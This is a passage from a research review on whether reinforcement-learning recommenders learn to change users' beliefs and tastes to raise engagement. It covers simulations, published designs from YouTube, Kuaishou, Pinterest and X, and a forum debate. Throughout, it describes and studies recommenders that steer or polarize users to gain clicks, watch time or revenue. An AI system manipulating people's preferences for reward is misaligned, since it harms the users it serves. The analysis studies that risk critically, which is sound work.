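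The recommenders that he rewarded for particular kinds of click needed longer training. The one rewarded for extreme clicks increased its click rate and its effect on beliefs together. It often pushed users beyond −0.8 or 0.8 before they moved back and settled at about those points. The one rewarded for moderate clicks didn't overshoot. It left most users at about −0.25 and 0.25, with the smallest group in the centre, because posts slightly off-centre already earned points. Depolarizing users was harder than polarizing them. Sparr's explanation is that an extreme post can push distant users away as well as attract nearby ones, and a recommender rewarded for moderate clicks can't use that repulsion to make users more moderate.

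The three simulations fit a pattern in which recommenders change users more when doing so increases engagement. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, polarization can nearly double a strong partisan's click rate, from 0.40 to 0.75. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, moving a user from the weaker region to the stronger one nearly doubles her engagement with an evenly mixed slate. In both simulations, recommenders that plan ahead change their users a great deal. Sparr's click-rewarded recommender had no comparable gain available. The simulations also differ in algorithm and much else, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it implies that evidence of influence on real people isn't enough to establish that a recommender has an incentive to influence them. Researchers also need to know whether people use a feed more after it has changed them.

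### Users modelled on real logs

These simulated users all follow rules that researchers wrote by hand. A common alternative is to fit a model to records of real users' behaviour and train the recommender on that model. Researchers built the simulator KuaiSim, for instance, from logs of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. It predicts whether a user will click, watch for a long time, like, comment, follow, forward, dislike or leave.

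Recent work on RL recommenders mostly uses such simulators to test whether a new method keeps users longer and collects more reward. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), for example, reports session length and cumulative reward. Its case study of filter bubbles compares the categories of items that two recommenders showed one user over three rounds, but does not examine whether her preferences changed. The simulators may also be poorly suited to studying tampering, because a recommender has little to gain from turning one kind of user into another if all users' clicks are much the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) found that click responses in KuaiSim varied little across users, though likes depended more on individual preferences.

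Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, do measure a change in preference, because their system is designed to produce one. The platform chooses a target item that a user has never tried, and the recommender learns to lead the user towards it through a series of intermediate items. In their example, a science-fiction fan gets *WALL-E*, then *Zootopia*, then the comedy *The Secret Life of Walter Mitty*. The simulated user is a model trained on real interaction histories to predict which item a person will accept next.

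The main measure is the "increment of interest", which is how much the path raises the logarithm of the predicted probability that the user accepts the target. If the probability rises from 0.5% to 2%, the increment is log 4, or about 1.39. The reward combines this with the target's rise in the user's predicted ranking and the average probability that she accepts the items along the path.

Ordinary RL training failed at this task. Within a few hundred updates, the recommender was giving all users nearly identical paths of ten items, the maximum length. Each extra item raised the reward on average, so lengthening paths was an easier way to increase reward than improving them. Hou and colleagues corrected this by subtracting the average reward per step, so that length alone adds nothing, and by crediting each item only with the rewards that follow it. They report that the corrected method outperformed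 earlier ones on three real-world datasets.

This is evidence that RL can find steering strategies in a model fitted to real data. But it doesn't show that training for engagement would produce the same behaviour, because the recommender is rewarded for steering, as Sparr's was when he rewarded it for extreme clicks. It also doesn't show that the paths would change real people. The model has learned which items tend to follow which in people's histories. Many people who watched *Zootopia* may have gone on to comedies because they already liked comedies. Adding *Zootopia* to a science-fiction fan's history then raises her predicted interest in comedy because it makes her look like one of those people, not because the film would change her. The measure also assumes that the user accepts every item on the path.

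Random exposure could help separate these explanations. For KuaiRand-Pure, the dataset on which KuaiSim was originally built, Kuaishou inserted randomly chosen videos into ordinary feeds. Because viewers' tastes didn't determine which of these videos they saw, researchers could compare the later clicks of people who had been shown different ones. The dataset holds about 1.4 million interactions from 27,000 users, or roughly 53 each, which may be enough to detect short-term effects but probably not slow changes in taste.

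### Users played by language models

Researchers can also give a language model a person's profile and a memory of past choices, and ask it to respond as that person would. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that language models can reproduce some patterns in human survey answers. These simulated users can react to the content of a post, and researchers don't need to write a formula for how their opinions change.

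*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether simulated users' tastes change with what they are shown. A recommender showed 50 simulated film viewers only action and horror, and the researchers asked them to rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages. The viewers came to rate action and horror more highly, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to give lower ratings to very different genres. The researchers interpret this as the exposure effect, people's tendency to grow fonder of what they see repeatedly, and call for further tests on other datasets. The recommender followed a fixed rule and learned nothing, so the result bears on whether feeds influence people, not on whether training rewards that influence. The language model may also have been continuing the pattern in its memory, without anything that corresponds to a changed taste.

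In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger simulation. An information cocoon is a feed that narrows as a recommender keeps learning from choices it has shaped. They simulated 5,000 shoppers for office products and 20,000 for toys and games, each based on a real Amazon purchase history. In each of 15 cycles, every shopper picked one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices. Newer recommenders, which generate a code for the next item instead of scoring a list of candidates, generally narrowed shoppers' feeds less than older ones.

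The recommenders in this simulation learn to predict choices and don't plan ahead. The results are about how varied the recommendations are, but researchers could also use the setup to study tampering. The language model rewrites each shopper's profile every few cycles, so they could compare early and late profiles under these recommenders and under one trained to maximize long-term rewards. The comparison might understate change, because each shopper also keeps her original profile as an anchor.

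It is uncertain whether these simulated people have tastes of their own. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, and found notable differences from human users. Popularity and network structure dominated the agents' behaviour, which may not reflect stable individual preferences. An agent with a real person's purchase history may be more consistent. If it isn't, a change in its ratings is weak evidence of how a person's tastes would change.

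### From simulated users to real ones

Simulations can show that an algorithm will find an exploitable effect if one exists and increases reward enough. Q-learning found one with six counts per user, and PPO found one with a small neural network in under half an hour on a laptop. These results weaken the objection that tampering is too subtle for present algorithms to learn, but they don't remove it, because the environments were small. The recommenders chose among three sources or six slates, and the effects appeared within a short session. A platform has millions of items, and any change in its users may take months to show in their clicks.

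No simulation can establish that recommendations make real users easier to please, even if the simulated users are more detailed. Researchers who fit a user model to logs may mistake people's existing tastes for effects of what those people saw. Researchers who simulate users with a language model need to check its responses against human ones before treating them as evidence about humans.

A more useful simulation would vary the size of the effect and find the point at which a recommender stops exploiting it. Sparr suggests similar future work, in which the click probabilities are lowered and the belief shifts shrunk until manipulation becomes infeasible. The threshold of about 2.6% per post calculated earlier is a starting point, but a learner with noisy data would need a larger effect. Experiments on real people could then show whether actual effects are close to that size.

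## What platforms have published about training their recommenders

Google, Kuaishou and Pinterest have published papers about recommenders they trained to optimize for results beyond the next click. Employees wrote these papers mainly to present new methods, so they often mention the details relevant to user tampering only in passing. Readers can still work out roughly what each company rewarded, how far ahead it counted rewards, and how engagement changed in live tests.

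### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a recommender in use at YouTube. It learns with REINFORCE, the algorithm that Krueger and colleagues used for their prisoner's dilemma. Each action is the choice of one video out of millions. A neural network summarizes the user's history as a list of numbers, called the user state, and uses it to calculate a probability for each video.

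A video's reward is zero if the user doesn't click on it. Otherwise the reward reflects "different user activities", though Chen and colleagues don't give the formula. The system also credits each video with the rewards that follow over the next 4 to 10 hours. Suppose the reward were minutes watched. If someone watched a 5-minute video at noon and another 40 minutes of videos by six o'clock, the first video could get credit for up to 45 minutes. Chen and colleagues also don't publish the value of the discount factor γ in their formulas.

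This recommender is one of many candidate generators at YouTube. A separate ranking model selects which of the recommender's suggestions appear on the homepage or in the side panel, so the RL system only partly determines what users see.

The YouTube recommender learns mostly from logs of what earlier and other YouTube recommenders showed people, which can bias what it learns. Chen and colleagues show this in a simulation of ten items with rewards from 1 to 10, where the old recommender shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. A learner that doesn't correct for this chooses the best item only 4.5% of the time, as often as the worst.

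Their solution, the off-policy correction, gives each logged example a weight of

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

where π is the probability that the new policy would choose the video and β is the probability that the old recommenders would. If the new policy would choose a video 5% of the time and the old ones chose it 1% of the time, the example counts five times. With this correction, the simulated learner always chooses item 10. In the live system, Chen and colleagues cap the weight at about 20 so that a few rare examples don't dominate training.

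A full correction would also include the same ratio for every later recommendation in the log, but Chen and colleagues drop those ratios because they make training too noisy. A video's credit therefore depends on what people did afterwards, when YouTube's existing recommenders were choosing most of the videos.

A second correction, called "top-K", accounts for pages that show several videos. The first correction keeps raising the probability of the best video until it is close to 1. The top-K correction multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos the policy should pick. With K = 16, the multiplier is nearly 16 for a video with a tiny probability, about 3.3 at a probability of 0.1, and practically zero at 0.5. Training therefore stops raising a video's probability once the video is almost certain to be among the 16, which leaves room for others.

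### What YouTube's tests compared

Chen and colleagues tested these changes one at a time on live YouTube traffic:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | Not reported |
| Off-policy correction | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each improvement became the control for the next test, so the gains don't add up to a total, a point also made in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The control and test versions used the same reward function in every experiment. The results therefore show the benefit of learning better from logs, but not of counting rewards over several hours. To measure that, YouTube would have had to compare the system with a myopic version of itself. The simulations don't show it either, because Chen and colleagues assumed in them that recommendations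 never change the user's state.

### What YouTube's staff said in public

The best-known public comment on this system comes from a talk that Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, gave at an AI conference in February 2019. The New Statesman quoted her as saying that YouTube could "lead the users towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content, and described the algorithm as a way to expand users' tastes to increase the time they spent on the site. The New York Times had published the quotation the week before in *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), a feature about Caleb Cain, who said he had fallen down an "alt-right rabbit hole" on YouTube.

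YouTube's management was less open. In WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube's 'rabbit hole' recommendation algorithm* (2019), Times reporter Kevin Roose recalled that executives were "cagey" when he asked about rabbit holes. He said the biggest breakthrough in his reporting was finding a video of a Google Brain researcher's talk.

Chen's remark is ambiguous. "State" is a technical term in RL, and her paper uses it for a summary that should capture a person's evolving interests. Leading users to a different state could mean changing those interests, or only introducing people to videos they hadn't known about. In a live test, the off-policy correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the videos that the control model suggested most often. That fits her point about unfamiliar content, but YouTube didn't report whether viewers' tastes changed.

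Cain's case is also weak evidence about this algorithm. He discovered the alt-right nearly five years before he gave it up, so much of his story probably predates the system that Chen and colleagues described in December 2018.

According to Google Research's *Minmin Chen* page, Google's researchers later added more exploration to an RL recommender and tested it on a platform with billions of users. They measured accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity, and used "user conversion" as a sign of users' long-term experience.

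### SlateQ on YouTube's homepage

Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, tested a different RL method, SlateQ, on YouTube's homepage. The test changed the ranking model, which controls what users see more directly than a candidate generator does.

Each page of recommendations is a slate. There are too many possible slates to learn a value for each, so SlateQ learns the long-term value of individual videos. It then calculates a slate's value by weighting each video's value by the probability that the user picks it.

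Ie and colleagues trained it on pairs of consecutive homepage visits. The target value for a video the user clicked is her immediate engagement plus the discounted value of her next homepage. Suppose she watches a video for 10 minutes, and her next homepage offers two videos with long-term values of 20 and 40, which she would pick with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. That homepage is worth 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25. If the discount between the visits is 0.8, the target for the first video is 10 + 0.8 × 25 = 30.

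The values of 20 and 40 include estimates for later visits, so credit can pass back over many visits even though each training example covers only two. In the live-test version, these values assume that the current policy will continue, not that the system will always make the best choice later.

People may return to the homepage after an hour or a week, so Ie and colleagues discount rewards by time. A reward at time t₂ counts γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c) as much as one at t₁, where c sets the time scale. For example, if γ were 0.9 and c were one day, a reward three days from now would count about 73% as much as one now. The real values are unpublished. They also cap each user's sequence of visits at "N days" without giving N.

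Ie and colleagues tested the system on a small share of YouTube's traffic for three weeks. The control was the production ranker, which scored videos by immediate expected engagement. Both models had the same network structure and input features. Unlike the REINFORCE experiments, this one compared a long-horizon system with a myopic one. Users spent more time engaged per session under the long-horizon system, a statistically significant difference. They show its size only in a chart of percentage changes, without giving an overall number.

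In their simulations, the long-horizon recommenders also recommended higher-quality documents. On the simulation's arbitrary scale, average quality was −0.54 for a myopic system and −0.31 for the best RL one, and the better documents led to longer sessions. As with the simulations of tampering, these results depend on the designers' rules for how users respond.

### Facebook, Spotify and Meta

Ie and colleagues also mention a 2018 paper that introduced Horizon, Facebook's open-source platform for training RL systems on logged data. Facebook used Horizon, among other things, to decide whether to send or drop each possible notification. The reward counted the user's activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for every notification sent. This is a narrower choice than filling a feed, which involves choosing from millions of posts.

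A more recent QCon speaker page advertises a talk on RL for user retention in large-scale recommenders by Gaurav Chakravorty, a Meta engineer who has worked on Facebook's video recommendations. The topic of a talk isn't evidence that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has deployed such a system.

Spotify's researchers have considered longer horizons than YouTube's few hours. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) aim to improve outcomes over several weeks or months, and apply their approach to podcast recommendations. They use RL to describe a listener's recurring relationship with the recommender, but say that long-term outcomes are difficult to measure and attribute. For example, if a listener still follows a podcast two months after it was recommended, many other recommendations may have played a part. The researchers therefore add assumptions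 that simplify the problem enough for them to build and test prototypes.

### Kuaishou's model of viewers and authors

Kuaishou published a paper in 2023 on using RL to improve user retention. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*. A ranking model already predicted several kinds of response to each video, and RL learned how much weight to give each prediction. Because rewards for retention are late and rare, the designers added quicker ones.

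Li and colleagues, also at Kuaishou, trained a newer system on the relationship between a viewer and an author (anyone who posts videos or streams live). It follows one viewer's interactions with one author and skips everything the viewer does in between, whereas earlier RL recommenders typically followed one user from request to request. A relationship can progress from a click to a longer view, a follow, and finally a virtual gift, which brings the platform revenue. Each of these actions earns a reward of 1, and the system estimates a separate long-term value for each.

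Kuaishou's model learns from chains of later behaviour, but the chains have many gaps. Kuaishou stores a limited history for each user, and its engineers could link an interaction to the previous one with the same author only 47% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict what the viewer's relationship with the author will look like at their next interaction. The main model trains partly on these predictions instead of observed behaviour.

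In offline tests, the discount factor was 0.9 per interaction, so the next interaction counts the same whether it comes tomorrow or in a year. The system sets a weight that raises or lowers the ranking score of each candidate video, but it doesn't select videos itself. There are usually fewer than 300 candidates.

Li and colleagues ran two live experiments in 2024, each with 20% of users in the treatment group. The first ran from July to October on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, another of the company's apps, and the second ran in November and December on Kuaishou's short-video feed.

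| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Kwai: total revenue | +38.64% |
| Kwai: weekly users who send gifts | +5.37% |
| Kwai: new followers for authors | +8.28% |
| Kuaishou: average watch time | +0.131% |
| Kuaishou: daily time in the app | +0.083% |
| Kuaishou: users returning weekly | +0.021% |

Revenue rose much more than the number of people sending gifts, so if gifts make up most of that revenue, the average giver spent about 30% more. The 95% confidence interval for the revenue gain is wide, from 13% to 60%. Li and colleagues say they calculated their intervals from the central limit theorem, which should put each estimate in the middle of its interval, but several are clearly off-centre. For a simplified version of the model, for example, the estimated revenue gain is 11.9% and the interval runs from 5.5% to 32.3%. The exact figures therefore need some caution.

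In a user simulator that Li and colleagues built from the KuaiRand data, their system raised watch time per session to more than six times that of an ordinary ranking model. On the live app, the gain in watch time was 0.131%. The live control was probably much stronger than the offline one, but the size of the difference still suggests that the simulated users were much easier to keep watching than real people.

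Li and colleagues list session length, watch time and click rate under "user satisfaction". This assumes that engagement reflects what users want, which Kleinberg and colleagues dispute.

### Generative recommenders with a reward model

Some companies use RL to tune generative recommenders, the newer kind that Yang and colleagues simulated. The reward may have a short horizon, which would make this less like the setting that worried Kasirzadeh and Evans than it sounds. The reward often comes from a reward model, a separate network that scores each recommendation.

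In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) discuss OneRec, Kuaishou's generative recommender, and a similar system called OxygenREC. They write that RL makes these systems agree with the reward model, which is the platform's ranker, and doesn't optimize long-term reward. They add that in a variant called OneRec-Think, RL mainly steers the model's reasoning towards predicting the user's next interaction. This is an outside view, since most of the researchers work at VK, a Russian technology company. If they are right, the time horizon such a system optimizes for depends on what the ranker predicts. Training with a ranker that estimates long-term value, as SlateQ does, would make the generator optimize for long-term value too.

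Matveev and colleagues' system plans ahead over a music-listening session. A track earns a reward of 1 if the user likes it, plus up to 0.1 for the share of it she listens to, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. They also apply the off-policy correction to several later recommendations, while Chen and colleagues applied it only to the current one. They tested the system only on a public dataset, with a trained model simulating users. They say RL is hard to deploy in recommenders because feedback is extremely sparse, it is unclear how to design the reward, the infrastructure is demanding, and offline tests are limited.

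### Pinterest's signals of a later return

Pinterest's researchers start with an objective that looks like RL but don't train on it. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, define the ideal as the largest expected value of

Σ γᵗ Rₜ

where Rₜ is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time after the recommendation at step t, and 0 otherwise.

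Return visits are rare and happen late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused one. RL would need a lot of interaction data and would have to choose from an extremely large number of items. A reward that suits the home feed may not suit search or notifications. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts whether someone will come back.

Wang and colleagues studied people who had been active on Pinterest on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers examined which behaviour on a given day came before this change. The strongest predictors were saving posts, which Pinterest calls Pins, and moving from one Pin to related ones, which the researchers call a "rabbit hole". After adjusting for how much people had seen, light browsing across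 many topics predicted a lower chance of becoming more active. The predictions were only moderately accurate, scoring 0.65 to 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

They also found that people with longer sessions came back sooner, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove longer sessions cause people to return. People who already like Pinterest probably save more, stay longer and return sooner whatever the feed shows them.

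Wang and colleagues turned these signs into three training signals:

- **Deeper sessions.** A Pin gets credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, with a discount for later events. With an invented γ of 0.9 and a value of 1 per save, saves at the second and fifth later events add up to 0.9 + 0.66 = 1.56.
- **Quick exits.** A Pin loses credit if the user opens it, closes it within a second and does nothing valuable afterwards. For less active users the limit is half a second.
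- **New interests.** If a user engages with a Pin that is unlike all her known interests, that example counts double in training.

The ranking models learn from these signals by ordinary supervised training. They predict the first two for each Pin, and the system adds the predictions to its ranking score, each with its own weight. To create the training data, Pinterest's engineers label each recommendation with what the user did afterwards that day, anywhere on the platform. So although Pinterest avoids RL, its models learn from chains of later behaviour, much as SlateQ does, but over a shorter period. The engineers choose the weights separately, aiming to improve retention while keeping immediate engagement steady, so results from beyond the session influence the ranking.

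Pinterest tested the signals on the home feed with 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. Credit for downloads and screenshots raised the number of "successful sessions", those with at least one meaningful action such as a save or a search, by 0.36%. Weekly active users rose by about 0.1%. The signal for new interests raised successful sessions by 0.1% and the share of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways by 0.18%. Pinterest also added credit for deeper sessions to its search, related-Pins and notification rankers, which improved each one's main measure by 0.14% to 0.25%.

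The first version of the quick-exit penalty used a one-second limit for everyone. It improved the home feed's overall numbers, but longer measurement showed less active users engaging less and coming back less. The penalty had also drawn activity away from other parts of Pinterest. The researchers found that quick exits mean different things for different users, and the version with two limits raised successful sessions by 0.16% and reduced hides and reports.

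The signal for new interests unusually rewards a model for drawing people beyond their established interests. Wang and colleagues present it as a way to help people find new uses for the platform. Its effect on the number of uses is the closest any of these live tests comes to measuring a change in interests.

### Per-item prediction at X

Judging by its published code, the feed on X (formerly Twitter) doesn't plan ahead. In the ranking code X released in 2023, a neural network predicts how likely the user is to respond to a post in each of about ten ways, such as liking it, replying or reporting it. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with a large negative weight for reports. A version from January 2026 uses a transformer based on the Grok language model to make the predictions, and still adds them up to score each post.

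Some of these responses, such as staying in the conversation below a post, take a few minutes. But the score has no term for what the user will do on later visits, or for how a post might affect her response to the next one. The code makes the scoring rule unusually clear, but outsiders can't tell from it what the live models have learned or how X has changed them since.

### What companies don't publish

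Companies choose what to publish and mostly report improvements. Pinterest described its failed penalty, but as a step towards a version that worked. If a long-horizon recommender made users angry or had no effect, its designers would have less reason to write about it. The published gains are therefore probably better than what companies usually get from trying RL.

Each paper also covers only part of a system. Chen and colleagues describe a candidate generator but not the ranker that decides which of its videos appear. Ie and colleagues describe a new term in YouTube's ranking score but not how the system combines it with the other predictions. The papers also omit important numbers, including YouTube's reward formula and the values that Pinterest gives to saves and downloads. The YouTube papers are several years old and can't show how the site works today.

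The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform could probably comply by naming watch history and likes, without revealing a discount factor or a training horizon. Regulators can ask the largest platforms to explain how their recommenders are designed and tested, but the answers don't have to be public.

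The table compares five of the systems.

| System | What earns reward | How far ahead | Later behaviour in training | Place in the pipeline | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE (2018) | Clicks and other activity, formula unpublished | 4 to 10 hours | Yes, from logged sequences | One of many candidate generators | Watch time +0.85% from the top-K correction |
| YouTube, SlateQ (2019) | Engagement | Up to "N days" | Yes, from pairs of visits | Homepage ranker | More engagement time, size shown only in a chart |
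| Kuaishou and Kwai, viewers and authors (2025) | Clicks, views, follows and gifts | Later interactions with the same author, γ = 0.9 in offline tests | Yes, partly predicted | Weight on the ranking score | Kwai revenue +38.64%, Kuaishou watch time +0.131% |
| Pinterest (2026) | Saves, downloads, screenshots and new interests, minus quick exits | Rest of the session or day | Yes, by supervised learning | Rankers for four parts of the platform | Successful sessions up 0.1% to 0.36% on the home feed |
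| X (2023 and 2026 code) | Predicted responses to each post | The post itself | No | Ranker | None published with the code |

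## Whether published designs reward changing the user

Several published recommenders reward a recommendation for what the user does later the same day, so they could gain reward from changes in the user that appear within that time. They would have much more trouble learning to gain reward by changing the user's political beliefs over several months. People who worry about tampering and people who doubt it mostly agree about how the systems work. They disagree about how small an effect a learner can find in noisy data, and about whether engineers and content creators do the long-term planning that the recommender doesn't.

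### What a working incentive needs

Under the definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. A deployed recommender would learn to change its users for the sake of reward only if four conditions held:

1. The reward depends on what users do later, beyond their response to the item on the screen.
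2. Training gives an early recommendation credit for a later change in the user.
3. The training data vary enough to show the link between the two.
4. The effect on users is large enough to stand out from noise.

The reward and the way credit is assigned determine whether training rewards changing the user. Whether the algorithm can learn this depends on how varied the data are and how large the effect is. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "revealed" when the algorithm can learn it.

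Whether the credit condition holds depends heavily on the horizon. Suppose a viewer likes a provocative video less than her usual ones and watches three fewer minutes today, but the video makes her watch one extra minute a day for the next year. Over the year, the platform gains 362 minutes. Training with a ten-hour horizon would count at most one of the extra minutes and record a loss of at least two. The video produces a net gain only if the horizon is longer than three days. If the viewer changed only after two months of such videos, even a two-month horizon would be too short.

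### Reasons to doubt that training finds it

Most ranking doesn't take a post's later effects on the user into account. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray describes optimizing for engagement as the dominant way that most, and perhaps all, large platforms select content. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains that platforms choose for each user the items they predict she will click on, reply to or retweet. Such a ranker, like the one X published, isn't rewarded for how a post affects her the following week.

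Adopting RL doesn't necessarily lengthen the horizon. Some companies use it mainly to make a generative recommender agree with their existing ranker, as Matveev and colleagues said of Kuaishou's OneRec. Other systems stop counting rewards at the end of a page or a listening session. A music recommender trained on session rewards could earn more by putting someone in the mood for dance music with its first track, but it earns nothing from what she likes next month. Discounting also shrinks distant rewards. At Kuaishou's offline setting of 0.9 per interaction, a viewer's gift to an author fifty interactions from now counts about 0.5% as much as a gift now.

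The systems also learn largely from logs of what earlier recommenders showed people, and those recommenders rarely tried to steer anyone. In the earlier example of a strong partisan, the best plan opened with seven opposing posts. If the existing feed randomly picks an opposing post for her 5% of the time, about one session in 1.3 billion opens with seven in a row.

But a learner may not need logs of the whole plan. In that example, one opposing post lost 0.3 clicks and added 0.04 to each own-side post that followed, and both effects appear in sessions with a single opposing post. If training detected a net gain in clicks, it would make opposing posts a little more common. The next logs would contain more of them, and retraining could continue from there. Q-learning can go further, because it can combine steps from different sessions into a sequence that no single session contains.

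Confounding is a harder problem. People who saw an opposing post probably differed from people who didn't, perhaps because they followed a few accounts on the other side, so their later clicks would differ even if the post had no effect on them. More logs of the same kind don't remove this bias. Randomly chosen recommendations would, but of the companies discussed earlier, only YouTube reported training its live recommender on any.

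Even with random recommendations, detecting small effects takes a lot of data. Suppose people click on 30% of posts of a certain kind, and an earlier recommendation raises that to 30.3%. An experiment needs about 370,000 later impressions in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rise is a tenth as large, it needs about 37 million per group. A large platform probably has that much data on broad categories of posts, but not on most individual videos.

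Slow changes in users are the hardest for a recommender to learn to cause. Stray and colleagues suggest that a single item usually has little effect on anyone, and that changes in thinking may come mostly from recurring themes over a long period. They add that the effects may be large for only a few people, which averages would hide. They describe these as difficulties for researchers, but a recommender that learns from average responses over a few hours would face them too. They also expect any feedback loop between a feed and its reader to level off, since people have limited time and also listen to friends and family. That would limit how much the platform could gain by changing someone.

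### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

Freitas-Groff (2021) raised the doubt about noise in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, the forum question discussed earlier, which he posted as zdgroff (2021). The replies over the next six weeks contain most of the arguments on both sides.

Ozzie Gooen replied that news organizations seem to change what people want, so an algorithm that leads people to those organizations probably does too. Freitas-Groff answered that news channels work through prolonged exposure, so a recommender would have to keep recommending their videos. He thinks the clicks on those videos would be worth far more to the recommender than any later change in the viewer. A single video could instead lead someone to watch a great many more, but he finds this unlikely. He writes that he would find it "quite scary" if he were wrong.

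His argument works well when the persuasive videos are popular. A recommender would show them anyway for the immediate clicks, and any change in the viewer would be a by-product. The argument doesn't cover the strategy that Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned, in which the persuasive posts lose clicks at first. Whether that strategy could ever work on a real platform depends on how people react, and the forum discussion contains no evidence on this.

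A participant called reallyeli prefers the simpler explanation in every case. People click on extreme political posts, so a click-maximizing algorithm shows them more, and they become more extreme as a result. SamClarke objected that it doesn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally" if changing their preferences is a good way to minimize its training loss. reallyeli then stopped using the word "intentionally" and asked what best explains why training selects that model. reallyeli guessed that even if extreme posts did not make people more predictable, training would select the same model rather than one that showed fewer of them.

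This question is very close to Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploited tampering. A company could apply the question by training one recommender on a week of rewards and another on the next click alone, then checking whether the first recommends items that get fewer clicks now but leave people clicking more on some narrower kind of item later. Ie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on YouTube's homepage but reported engagement, not what viewers came to like.

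Another participant, nora, argued that there is strong pressure towards changing people's preferences if those preferences are malleable in the way Russell describes and algorithms are strong enough to detect this. She thinks both conditions are likely, but nobody in the thread gave a measurement of either.

Rohin Shah, an AI-safety researcher, went through several widely read arguments that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles and found them unconvincing. A commenter replied that social media companies have an incentive to spend billions on RL agents that keep people on their platforms for as long as possible. Shah answered that this is reason enough to consider the hypothesis but not to conclude that it is true, and that the data he had seen did not seem "kind to the hypothesis". He also gives little weight to the worries of people who study recommenders, because he suspects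 weak arguments drew them to the subject.

His caution makes sense for claims about what recommenders have done to society, but a particular system's published design is better evidence of what it rewards than general reasoning is.

### Kasirzadeh and Evans's claims about industry

Kasirzadeh and Evans claim that the learnability of user tampering is "practically uniformly present" among leading RL recommenders, and that industrial RL recommendation is "predominantly done with Deep Q-learning". Both claims can be checked against the published designs. The table shows how the systems described earlier learn.

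| System | How it learns |
|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Deep Q-learning |
| YouTube candidate generator | REINFORCE |
| YouTube homepage ranker (SlateQ) | Long-term value of each video under the current policy |
| Kuaishou and Kwai, viewers and authors | Long-term value of each kind of response |
| Kuaishou's OneRec | RL towards a reward model |
| Pinterest rankers | Supervised prediction |
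| X ranker | Supervised prediction |

Only Facebook's notification system clearly uses deep Q-learning. SlateQ and the Kuaishou system for viewers and authors are related, since they also estimate long-term values. This small sample of what companies chose to publish can't show what most of the industry does, but it doesn't support the word "predominantly".

The risk depends partly on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates an action's value assuming the best choices will follow, so in principle it can find a plan for steering users that no past recommender carried out. In its live test, SlateQ estimated a video's value assuming the current policy would continue, which makes long plans harder to find. YouTube's REINFORCE system has a similar limit because its logs record what happened when older recommenders chose the later videos.

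The claim that user tampering is almost universally learnable is too strong, because a path in the causal diagram makes an incentive possible but does not guarantee one. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their description of leading systems on a survey of the research literature, and some deployed systems don't fit it. For example, when RL only trains a generator to agree with a short-sighted ranker, no path runs through the user's interests to a later reward. Learning to tamper also requires varied enough data and a large enough effect, and nobody has shown both for any deployed system in the table.

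As evidence that major platforms already use RL, they cite two Facebook papers, one on Horizon, the toolkit behind the notification system, and one on how often to deliver a product to users. This evidence is narrower than the worry, because choosing when to contact people gives a system less scope to change their political opinions than choosing the posts they read. It may give more scope to form habits, however. A system with a long enough planning horizon could learn that frequent notifications in a user's first weeks make her check the app without prompting later, though the penalty on each notification discourages this.

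Flodorner raised the same Horizon paper on the forum as a reason for greater concern. The use of deep Q-learning suggests at least some short-term planning, Flodorner argued, but the paper's analysis of its experiments is too brief to show whether a myopic bandit could have achieved the same results. Google and Facebook did not respond to questions about their use of RL, according to *Research Shows Recommender Systems Can Use AI To Manipulate Our Preferences*, silverjacket's Slashdot summary of an IEEE Spectrum report on Carroll and colleagues' simulations.

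### Signals that predict a return

Companies' stated objectives are the clearest sign that ordinary ranking is starting to optimize for longer horizons. Wang and colleagues write that recommenders' objectives have moved from short-term signals towards long-term engagement and retention. Their method at Pinterest relies on three correlations: deeper actions go with longer sessions, longer sessions with returning sooner, and returning sooner with retention.

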